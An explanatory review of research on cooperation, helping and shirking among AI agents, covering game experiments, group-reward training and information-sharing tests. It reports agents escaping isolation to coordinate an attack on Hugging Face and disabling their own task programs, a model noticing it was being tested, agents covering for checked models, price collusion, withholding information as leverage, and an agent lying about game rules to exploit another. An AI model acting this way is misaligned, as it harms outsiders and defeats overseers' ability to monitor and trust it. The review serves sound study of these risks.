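# Prosocial behaviour among AI agents: helping others, discouraging cruelty and stopping destructive acts

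## What prosocial behaviour means for AI agents and how it is tested

Prosocial behaviour benefits others, often with some sacrifice by the one who acts. The term comes from the study of people. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), a paper on how people treat chatbots, describes two common forms: practical support, such as helping with a task or sharing information, and emotional support, such as comforting someone. Both forms now occur between AI systems because these systems increasingly work together.

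An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps. Today a language model usually chooses the actions. The user states the goal in ordinary words, and the developer gives the model tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes that an agent may delegate tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. For example, one agent might hand out work to subagents while another reviews the code they write. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) mentions a project in which dozens of copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, worked together to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check.

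An agent can help another agent by giving up computing time, sharing what it has found, or consoling it when it reports trouble. It can discourage cruelty by objecting when one agent abuses or exploits another, reporting the abuse, or penalising the abuser. It can also try to stop a destructive act, for instance by blocking a command that would wipe a database or alerting a person in time to prevent it.

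Discouraging cruelty requires a norm, a shared expectation about how group members should act, which the group upholds by approval and disapproval. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a norm, such as a rebuke, a fine or removal. For an AI agent, the norm is often written into its instructions. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated a social network on which agents advertise products and compete for users' votes. The instructions prohibited deceptive claims, and any agent could report another. In the simplest version, a single report removed the accused agent, which earned nothing from then on.

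When applied to agents, words such as "cruelty" and "altruism" describe conduct without implying feelings. Cassel and colleagues say that they measure only "apparent" regard for other agents. Suppose an agent has to design an unpleasant experiment on another model and, unasked, adds a way for that model to leave. The agent writes the same code whether it is acting for the other model's sake or from a general aversion to anything that resembles harm.

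### The public goods game

Helping is easy to explain when it also benefits the helper, but harder in social dilemmas, where each agent does best by being selfish and yet all do worse if everyone is selfish than if everyone cooperates. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, which DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* describes using two suspects in separate cells. If both keep silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies against the other, the one who testifies goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if they both testify than if they both keep silent.

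The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Take four players with 20 tokens each. Every player decides, without knowing the others' choices, how many tokens to pay into a common pot. For each token in the pot, every player receives 0.4, including those who paid nothing. If player $i$ pays in $c_i$ tokens, that player ends the round with

$$20 - c_i + 0.4\,(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4).$$

| What happens | Each player who pays 20 | Each player who pays 0 | Group total |
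|---|---|---|---|
| All four pay | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three pay, one holds back | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One pays, three hold back | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Nobody pays | – | 20 | 80 |

For each token a player contributes, that player gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6 no matter what the others do, while the group as a whole gets 1.6. A player who holds back while the other three contribute therefore ends with 44, more than the 32 from joining in. If all four players reason this way, each ends with 20. Economists call it free-riding when someone takes the benefit without contributing.

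*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of the game. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor $\alpha$ and divides it among $N$ players, with $\alpha$ greater than 1 and smaller than $N$. If $\alpha$ were below 1, contributing would reduce the group's total, so nobody should do it. If $\alpha$ were above $N$, players would get back more than a token for each one they contributed, and there would be no dilemma. In the four-player game $\alpha$ is 1.6. The paper uses the same factor with seven agents, so if all seven share one pot, a player gets back only about 0.23 of each token they contribute, and the incentive to free-ride is stronger.

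The four-player version comes from experiments on people, and Teo (2026) ran it with language models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens, then contribute less over the ten rounds. Contributions from the models, six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 family, stayed level or rose. Teo interprets this to mean that the models choose a level of cooperation to suit the type of game and keep to it, whereas people revise their view of one another. If so, a model and a person can contribute the same amount on average but decide how much to contribute in different ways. Many experiments, with people and with models, also add a stage in which players can spend tokens to punish each other.

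### Two meanings of "reward"

To "reward" an agent for cooperating can mean two quite different things, and researchers use the one word for both.

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's actions and adjusts the model's internal parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. These changes remain after the scoring stops. In DeepMind's Gathering game, for example, two agents earn points by collecting apples, and either can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play but earns no points itself. Over many thousands of games, the agents learned to leave each other alone when apples were plentiful and to fire more often when apples were scarce. They learned this from their scores, without being given a description of the game.

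A payoff in a prompt is only text and doesn't change the model's parameters. The model reads that mutual cooperation is worth three points, makes its choice, and may read in the next round that it now has three points. The agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations work this way, although the votes they win are called rewards. A program writes the latest vote count into each agent's prompt and keeps the last five rounds there. An agent can adapt to that feedback, but the adaptation depends on text that later rounds replace.

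Models do not reliably treat the numbers in a prompt as stakes. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and multiplied every penalty by a constant, from 0.01 up to 1,000. This scaling does not change the incentives of a player who cares only about the penalties, yet cooperation shifted substantially, often in opposite directions in different models. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative", which is hard to explain if the models simply weigh the penalties.

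How models respond to payoffs described in a prompt may therefore reveal little about how they would behave after training on those payoffs. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) started with language models that leaned towards cooperation and trained them by ordinary reinforcement learning, each agent on its own score, in a prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games. The models turned greedy, and average scores settled at the level that mutual greed produces. Prompting the original models would have correctly shown that they were cooperative, but not that training on the same payoffs would make them greedy.

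The inference also fails in the other direction, because agents learn whatever the scoring rewards during training. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) covers games such as Avalon, in which players with hidden roles try to work out each other's roles. After reinforcement learning, agents became particularly good at inferring roles and predicting other players' decisions. They learned to sway other players' votes when the reward explicitly counted that effect. A model that is only told about the same incentive in its prompt has not had this training.

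Some effects of training carry over to new settings. *You Only Align Once* (2026) fine-tuned a model on a single social-dilemma exercise and then placed it, with no further training, in a quite different simulated society. A measure of its leaning towards cooperation started at −0.8 and rose by 0.046, against 0.002 for an unmodified model. The difference is small but real, and it came from training on examples rather than on reward. The distinction between prompting and training is also less clear for agents that keep learning while in use, because the rewards they earn help shape what they do later. *Cooperative Agents*, part of an online course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats these agents separately from those that stay fixed after training.

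### Games, simulations and incidents

Economic games, such as the two above, take the fewest resources to run and are the easiest tests to control. An experimenter can change one thing and see how an agent's choice changes, or compare how different models choose in the same position. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games with the same prompts. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% of choices for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The last round is especially informative because nobody can retaliate after it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices through round nine but never in round ten, the last, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round.

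These figures date quickly. Across successive small OpenAI models the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, and across Google's it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%, so a rate applies only to the model version tested. It may also apply only to the wording used. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote many versions of seven games, including the public goods game, changing the presentation but not the payoffs. A rule fitted to a model's choices in some versions often predicted its choices in another version poorly, compared with a rule fitted directly to that version. Most of the models were small or already old, and DeepSeek-R1, the one built for step-by-step reasoning, was more consistent. Games have a similar weakness when people play them. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) cites the dictator game,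 in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Players become less generous when the rules also let them take money.

Simulated workplaces and societies are more realistic but less controlled. They can show whether an agent helps, objects or reports when nobody has set out the choice for it, and what happens when many agents react to one another over time. In one of Cassel and colleagues' workplaces, an agent has queued computing jobs on a shared server with just enough capacity to meet its deadline. A second agent arrives and cannot run anything. The first agent can cancel or pause some of its jobs, or carry on. Ye and Steinhardt's social network runs for 15 rounds with up to 64 agents, half of them disposed to break the rules. This is enough to show whether a reporting system removes the right agents.

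But people still write these scenarios, and the agent may realise that it is in one. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being in a test that Apollo could not treat its results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment. This is a problem for tests of kindness because an agent that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well that it may lack elsewhere.

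Records of real incidents avoid part of this problem, since the consequences are real and no experimenter planned the conduct. They can show what agents have done, including things nobody had thought to test, but they are much weaker evidence of why agents did it. In July 2026 roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skill, and many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and thought. They could not question the main model involved, and their remit did not cover how training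 had produced the behaviour. They relied on other AI agents to analyse most of the material because there was so much of it, and those agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while.

### Help for agents, harm for outsiders

In the Hugging Face attack, agents helped each other at a cost to themselves. Some volunteered to disable the program that their own task required, to find out whether the system would then load an easier one for everybody. If the trick failed, the volunteer would almost certainly fail its task. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and joined anyway, partly from a general inclination to help their peers. By the definition at the start, this was prosocial behaviour towards the other agents, although it harmed Hugging Face, an outsider.

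This possibility doesn't show up in the public goods game, because everyone affected by the payoffs is a player. Suppose instead that the four players are sellers and that "paying in" means keeping to a high price. The sellers' payoffs could be identical, but their gains would come from customers. Ye and Steinhardt cite earlier research in which competing pricing agents settled on prices above the competitive level, at consumers' expense. Many would call that collusion, though writers disagree on whether secrecy or harm to others defines it.

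Even ordinary help can harm a third party. An agent that gives up its place in the computing queue may miss its user's deadline. The Cooperative AI Foundation suspects that most people would prefer an assistant that protects their interests to one that always puts the common good first. Developers have a related concern because they often use one model to check another, and covering for the model being checked is also a form of help. Cassel and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown a link in current models between regard for other agents and this kind of cover-up.

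## Training agents with rewards for the success of others

An agent trained only on its own score tends to stop helping others when helping lowers that score. One remedy is a group reward, which depends partly or wholly on how well other agents do, so helping them can raise the helper's reward.

### How a shared reward makes helping pay

The simplest group reward blends an agent's own score with the group's average. Take $n$ agents, let agent $i$ earn $r_i$ points, and choose a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The trainer then replaces $r_i$ with

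$$r_i' = (1-w)\,r_i + w\cdot\frac{r_1+r_2+\dots+r_n}{n}.$$

At $w=0$ the agent is purely selfish. At $w=1$ all the agents receive the same score, so an agent raises its own score by giving up its result whenever the others gain more in total than it loses. One hypothesis is that the agents that sacrificed their own runs in the Hugging Face attack had learned to do so from a group reward.

Suppose one agent can help another at a cost of 1 point to itself and a gain of 3 to the other. The helper's own score falls by 1. The group's total rises by 2, so its average rises by $2/n$. The helper's training reward changes by

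$$-(1-w) + \frac{2w}{n},$$

which is positive once $w$ exceeds $n/(n+2)$.

| Agents in the group | Rise in the group average | Helping pays once $w$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The act of help is the same in every row, but a shared reward encourages it less as the group grows, because the helper bears the whole loss while the benefit is spread over more agents. This holds when the help reaches only one agent. If the same act gave 3 points to every other member, a bigger group would make helping more attractive, and with five agents a weight of about 0.31 would be enough.

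A trainer can also avoid the dilution by using the group's total instead of its average, which makes the threshold one third for a group of any size. But a larger group makes it harder for a learner to detect the effect of its own help, which researchers call the credit assignment problem, because the other agents' scores vary for reasons unrelated to the helper. The benefit of helping stays at 2 points while the random variation in the total grows roughly with the square root of $n$, so the number of games a learner needs to notice the benefit grows in proportion to $n$.

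The formula also includes only the agents in the group. If the help in the example took 5 points from an outsider, it would do more harm than good, but the helper's training reward would stay the same.

### Early experiments with small agents

Researchers tried several rewards for the success of others on small neural networks before anyone applied them to language models. DeepMind's Gathering agents, which fired at each other when apples ran short, had trained only on their own scores. Leibo and colleagues, who ran that experiment, also built a second game, Wolfpack, for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Two wolves chase a prey, and when one catches it, any wolf close by shares in the reward. The wolves learned to hunt together. Some found each other first and then searched for the prey, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

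In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes and colleagues (2018) kept individual scores but subtracted penalties for inequality. An agent received one penalty, a kind of guilt, when it had recently earned more than the others, and another, a kind of envy, when it had earned less. Guilt got agents to do their share of the cleaning in a game where apples grow only while somebody cleans a river. Envy worked better in a game where over-picking destroys the orchard, because envious agents fired a penalty beam at the over-pickers.

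In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), Baker randomly changed from game to game how much each agent's reward depended on each other agent's success. The agents had only uncertain information about these dependencies, so each had to work out from the others' behaviour who was likely to treat it well. They learned to return favours, to take account of how a stranger had treated third parties, and to form teams.

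In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang and colleagues (2020) let each agent give reward points to others. The agents learned how much to give by estimating how the reward would change the recipient's learning. In the river game, they learned to divide the work, with one cleaning the river and the other picking apples and rewarding the cleaner.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained a small language model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards taken from moral philosophy. A duty-based reward penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and a utilitarian reward equalled the sum of both players' scores. The model learned to cooperate, and training with these rewards could also undo a selfish strategy it had learned earlier.

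### Individual reward, summed reward and Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues made the fullest comparison in language models, and their agents turned greedy when each trained on its own score. Their most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, shows clearly how greed loses points. In each of ten rounds, two agents divide ten coins. Each holds a private rock, paper or scissors hand. A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the agent with the losing hand. Each agent sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

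The pair does best if both agents report their hands honestly and the winner takes all ten coins. They then earn 100 points a round, or 50 each on average, since each agent wins half the time. If both always demand all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. Agents that trained on their own scores ended at exactly 27.5, because they reported their hands honestly but still demanded all the coins.

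The three training methods differ in the credit they give a move, the number by which training makes it more or less likely. In all three, the training program plays several games from the same random starting point and compares how well the agent did from that move onwards with the average of the other games. The difference is the move's "advantage". Write $A_t$ for the agent's own advantage in round $t$ and $B_t$ for its partner's. The credit for a move is then

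$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{individual reward:}\quad & A_t\\
\text{summed reward:}\quad & A_t + B_t\\
\text{Advantage Alignment:}\quad & A_t + \beta\gamma\, B_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k .
\end{aligned}
$$

The partner's results don't count under individual reward, and count as much as the agent's own under summed reward. In Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had devised for small networks, the weight on the partner's results depends on how well the agent has been doing. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of this term, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes recent rounds matter more.

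Suppose a move lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Individual reward gives the move a credit of −1, so the agent learns to avoid it. Summed reward always gives it +2. Under Advantage Alignment, the credit depends on earlier rounds. If the agent came out 2 points ahead in each of the last two rounds, the sum is 3.42, the weight on the partner's gain is about 3.1, and the credit is about +8.2. If it came out 2 points behind in both, the credit is about −10.2. The agent therefore learns to reciprocate, helping its partner after things have gone well and stopping after they have gone badly.

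The formula assumes that the partner also seeks to maximise its own reward. If the partner gains after treating the agent well and loses after treating it badly, treating the agent well becomes the partner's best choice. Training requires access to the partner's advantages, but the trained model acts only on what it observes.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion parameters by each method, eight times over, and then paired them up. These are the average points per round in Trust-and-Split:

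| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Individual with individual | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed with summed | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed with individual | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with individual | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with summed | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Summed reward works very well when every agent has it, with a score of 49.9, almost the maximum, but very badly against a greedy partner. The cooperator gives up the coins whenever the partner values them more, and gets only half when it values them more itself, because the partner still demands all ten. An ideal cooperator would average 25 against an ideal greedy agent, but the actual cooperators averaged only 17.5.

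The summed reward itself encourages agents to give way to a greedy partner, so their having practised only with other cooperators does not fully explain this behaviour. When the greedy partner holds the winning hand, giving way produces 100 points in total and resisting produces 55. Unless resistance changes how the partner plays later, an agent that maximises the sum should keep giving way, however one-sided the result. The exploiter gains only 0.7 points a round, earning 50.6 instead of the 49.9 that two cooperators each get, while its partner loses more than 32.

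Agents trained with Advantage Alignment give up some of the joint gain to protect themselves against greedy partners. They get 26.2 against such a partner, close to what a greedy agent would get in their place. They also take somewhat more than their share from unconditional cooperators, so they have learned something closer to reciprocity than to generosity.

The method isn't reliable yet. In each of the two bargaining games, two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents. For Trust-and-Split, this implies that the six good runs scored about 46 points with their own kind. $\beta$ is also hard to choose. If it is too large, agents can raise their credit by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down into malformed output.

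### What ordinary training does to cooperation

Few developers train models on bargaining games, but most models go through post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. This can change how models cooperate even though nobody is rewarding cooperation. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of models from seven families of small open models. The first version had only learned to predict text, the second had also learned to imitate example answers, and the third had then been trained on people's preferences or on rewards. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

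Post-training made the models worse at sustaining cooperation when they could see more past rounds. Showing them forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the raw models, 8 points after imitation training, and 11 points after preference or reward training. Most of the change occurred during imitation training, before the models received any rewards.

Liu and colleagues also found less cooperation overall after post-training. In a donation game, where a player can give points to each of two others at its own expense, raw models that could see forty rounds donated about 54% of the time and fully trained ones about 10%. Three of the seven model families account for most of this drop. The raw models in those families cooperated nearly all the time in the donation game, and in the public goods game they contributed in 98% to 100% of rounds whether each contributed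 token returned 0.8 to every player or only 0.4. A model that contributes regardless of the payoff is probably not weighing the payoff, so some of the lost cooperation may never have been a decision to cooperate.

Results from the other four families support this. In the public goods game, their average contribution rate rose from about 30% in the raw versions to 53% in the fully trained ones at the most favourable payoff, and from 26% to 41% at the least favourable. The effect of a longer history is more robust. In the same four families, showing more of the past reduced cooperation by about 3 points in the raw models, 7 after imitation and 9 after the final stage.

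Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer memory hurts cooperation through a feedback loop in which one player holds back, the other sees it and holds back too, and neither readily starts cooperating again. In a separate test, they either showed models records of earlier public goods games or hid them. Showing the records lowered contributions by 16 points after imitation training and by 22 after the final training stage. Contributions still fell, by 16 and 12 points, when the prompt said that this was the last round. The models therefore seem to be reacting to how the group behaved rather than planning ahead, although model families differed widely.

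Later training can restore cooperation. The researchers followed one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages. After training on human preferences, it cooperated 39% of the time across five games with forty rounds visible. The rate rose to 53% after the next stage, which rewarded it for obeying explicit instructions about its answers, a task with no obvious connection to cooperation.

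### Whether shared outcomes invite shirking

Paying a team for its joint result can lead members to slack off. Holmström's 1982 analysis of "moral hazard in teams" covers the case where others can't easily see a member's effort. Suppose the effort would raise the team's output by $\Delta Y$ and cost the member $\kappa$, and the member receives a share $\alpha$ of the output. The effort is worthwhile for the team if $\Delta Y > \kappa$, but worthwhile for the member only if $\alpha\,\Delta Y > \kappa$, so a self-interested member shirks when $\alpha\,\Delta Y < \kappa < \Delta Y$.

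*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a text game in which each agent must pick one of several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only one other agent can find out which, but checking reduces its reward by 0.10 and means skipping an easy question of its own worth 0.35. It can then post an anonymous warning. Every agent receives a reward of 0.15 if its own final choice is right and 0.50 if everyone's is.

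With two agents, each earns 0.55 if both investigate and pass on a correct warning that the other uses, and 0.35 if neither investigates. An agent that investigates alone ends with −0.10, while its partner gets 0.50. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does best to help if it expects the other to help, but it must be more than 90% sure. Investigating takes 0.45 in total from its reward and adds 0.50 only if the partner investigates too. With ten agents, all nine others must do their part, so each would have to be about 98.8% reliable for the chance that they all do to reach 90%. A shared reward therefore also becomes a weaker incentive as the group grows, because success depends on more agents even though the reward for it stays the same.

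The table gives the share of opportunities in which each model paid to investigate.

| Agents in the group | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 90% | 37% | 48% |
| 3 | 100% | 74% | 46% | 33% |
| 5 | 97% | 38% | 41% | 27% |
| 10 | 96% | 15% | 44% | 18% |

Claude Opus 4.8 behaved as Holmström's theory predicts. As the group grew, it investigated less and turned to its own easy question instead, while its answers remained valid throughout. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also investigated less, but the share of its answers that followed the required format fell from 44% to 13%, so much of its decline may be due to confusion. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hardly shirked at all. Its groups of ten still succeeded only 69% of the time, which is about what to expect even without shirking if each agent is right 96% of the time ($0.96^{10}\approx 0.66$).

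This table is not a ranking of generosity. In another experiment, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour so that investigating was certain to bring team success, and varied the tested agent's share of the team reward. When investigating helped the team but left the agent itself worse off, GPT-5.6 Sol never investigated in 1,395 decisions, and neither did Nemotron-3 Ultra. Claude Opus 4.8 investigated 46% of the time, Muse Spark 70%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 98%. All five answered questions about the payoffs almost perfectly, so the difference lies in how they acted on that information. In one explanation, Fable 5 noted that it would earn slightly more by not helping, but declined to trade the other agent's safety for that.

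These are reactions to payoffs stated in a prompt, without any training on them. Malenfant also tested optimisation, using a program called GEPA that repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions and keeps the versions that score better. GEPA doesn't change the model's parameters, but like training, it searches for whatever raises the score. When the target was the team's score, Muse Spark's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while the rate at which it investigated fell from 51% to 0.3%.

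Under the new instructions, agents relied on a shortcut. In the games used for optimisation, the unsafe option always looked most valuable, so an agent could take the second best without anyone helping. When Malenfant broke that pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. The original, unoptimised Muse Spark succeeded 89% and 100% of the time in those conditions, so rewarding the team's success had removed helping behaviour that the team needed once the pattern changed.

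Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, rewards help for the difference it makes. For each visible situation, it sets up every possible arrangement of the hidden facts, so that no shortcut works in all of them. It then replays each game with and without the investigation. The helper gets extra credit only if investigating beats the best alternative in every arrangement, after subtracting any losses from investigating. With instructions produced this way, Muse Spark investigated and succeeded every time under all three patterns. CREDIT worked less well on smaller models, which often investigated but then failed to pass on or use what they had learned.

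Imitation has a similar weakness, in that it can teach a model to make sacrifices for its team without teaching it to help effectively. After training on scripted examples of good teamwork, a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, went from almost never making the sacrifice of investigating to making it 75% of the time. But useful information got through in only 6% of cases, and the team succeeded in fewer than 1%.

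### Whether trained helpfulness carries over

A developer who trains agents to help each other in one setting needs to know how those agents will behave with new partners and on other tasks. The evidence on new partners is more encouraging than the evidence on other tasks. Piche and colleagues froze an agent trained with Advantage Alignment and trained a new agent to maximise its own reward against it. The new agent learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned more reward. They repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model without this training, set to think only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the new agent began to exploit the larger model, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted.

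The trained reciprocity held up against an opponent that was looking for weaknesses, which is a harder test than meeting another cooperator, but it was still the same two-player game. The reciprocity also took training. Prompting an untrained model to return good for good and bad for bad worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in either bargaining game.

Tennant and colleagues found that some of the moral strategies their model learned in the prisoner's dilemma carried over to other simple two-player games. But those games share a format, and a model can do well in several of them simply by picking the action that worked before. *You Only Align Once* tested transfer from one exercise to a simulated society, a larger change, and found a small gain.

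Surprisingly small changes can prevent improvements from carrying over. Muse Spark's optimised instructions failed when only the position of the unsafe option changed. In Liu and colleagues' public goods game, models trained on preferences or rewards contributed about 9 points more than their imitation-trained predecessors when the game lasted one round, but about 1 point less over 200 rounds. A developer who tested only single decisions would have concluded that the last stage of training made the models more cooperative.

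When a scripted partner was certain to do its part, Fable 5 investigated in 98% of the decisions where doing so lost it points. In the full game with another live agent, it investigated in only 27%, and its teams never succeeded. If a model's willingness to help can differ this much between two versions of one game, a high score in either is weak evidence of how it will behave in a third version.

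Agents can also keep helping when their help is no longer useful. When Malenfant reversed the pattern of unsafe options, Claude Opus 4.8, given CREDIT's instructions, still paid to investigate every time. After the reversal, an agent could do at least as well in every case without investigating, so the payments did not benefit the team.

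## Whether agents help each other without a reward, and whom the help harms

An agent may refuse to help only because it would lose too many points, or help only because it would get a share of a team's reward. Experiments in which helping has no effect on the helper's own points or reward rule out both explanations.

### When sharing costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built such an experiment as an office game. Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds, starting with 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, divided among them. Each agent always has two open tasks, each requiring four particular pieces, and earns 10,000 dollars for every task it submits. A public directory lists who holds each piece, and agents can send any number of requests and replies. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy, so it neither loses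 nor earns anything by sharing. Every agent is prompted to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate.

The best strategy is to ask every holder for whatever is missing, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A program that followed this strategy completed 204 tasks on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 completed only 17% as many.

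A poor score can mean that agents are unwilling to share, or that they are bad at asking and submitting. To tell these apart, the researchers had a program take over either the requests or the replies. When the program requests every missing piece on the agents' behalf, a low score suggests that agents are withholding information. When it answers every request truthfully, agents can't withhold anything, so a low score suggests that they are bad at asking or submitting. The table gives each model's output as a share of the maximum.

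| Model | Normal game | Program sends the requests | Program sends the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly in the normal game, but for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to 86% when the program made the requests, so it was willing to share but poor at asking. o3 did no better when the program made the requests but reached 95% when the program replied to them, so it could ask and submit well, but the other copies of o3 often didn't answer.

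Even partial withholding hurts performance a lot in this game, because a task needs all four pieces. If each request has an independent 60% chance of being answered, all four pieces arrive on the first attempt only about 13% of the time.

Yadav and colleagues also class o3-mini and GPT-5-mini as unwilling, but the evidence for these two is weaker. In the normal game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests. When the program took over making requests, which should have made the game easier, o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17%. The program sent requests to every listed holder in every round, and the number of messages per completed task rose from about 4 to 23. o3-mini then submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it already had everything it needed, down from 95%. Difficulty handling so many messages seems to explain its lower score at least as much as withholding does.

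The agents' private notes contain evidence of unwillingness to share mainly for o3. A keyword search found talk of withholding or leverage in 39% of o3's notes, 8% of GPT-5-mini's and 0.1% of o3-mini's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything, so that it could "retain what I need", although senders always keep a copy of what they send. Some of the withholding may therefore come from agents treating information as something they lose when they share it.

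Yadav and colleagues also conclude that capability does not predict cooperation, since o3 did far worse than the weaker o3-mini. Eight models are too few to establish this, because the correlation they found, 0.16, is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. All eight models date from 2025, so the scores are for an earlier generation.

### Instructions, payment and hidden scores

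The researchers then tried three remedies separately. The first stated the best strategy in the prompt. The second paid an agent 1,000 dollars, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece it shared. The third hid the board showing what other agents had earned. The table gives the number of tasks completed, out of a maximum of about 204.

| Model | Normal game | Explicit instructions | Payment for sharing | Hidden scores |
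|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

Payment nearly tripled o3's output, which fits the view that o3 could share but had no incentive to. A purely selfish agent would also share for payment, so the result does not show that o3 came to care about the group. The payment was a line in the prompt, not a training reward. Some paid agents began sending pieces that nobody had requested. The game ignored duplicates, so agents could not earn more by resending the same piece. A real system would need a similar safeguard.

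Explicit instructions doubled GPT-5-mini's output and helped it more than payment did, even though its problem had looked like unwillingness. One reason may be that the instructions not only explained how to play but also told agents to send information to whoever asked for it, which made clear that "cooperate" meant answering requests.

Hiding scores helped most of the weaker performers, which is consistent with comparison having made them competitive. But the same change also removed public notices and each agent's record of its earlier thoughts, so hiding the scores may not have caused the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 instead completed 15% fewer tasks, though its results varied enough between runs that this could be chance.

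### Favours that bypass review

Some agents in the office game withheld help even though they had been instructed to cooperate. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found agents that helped without being instructed to, and sometimes did damage.

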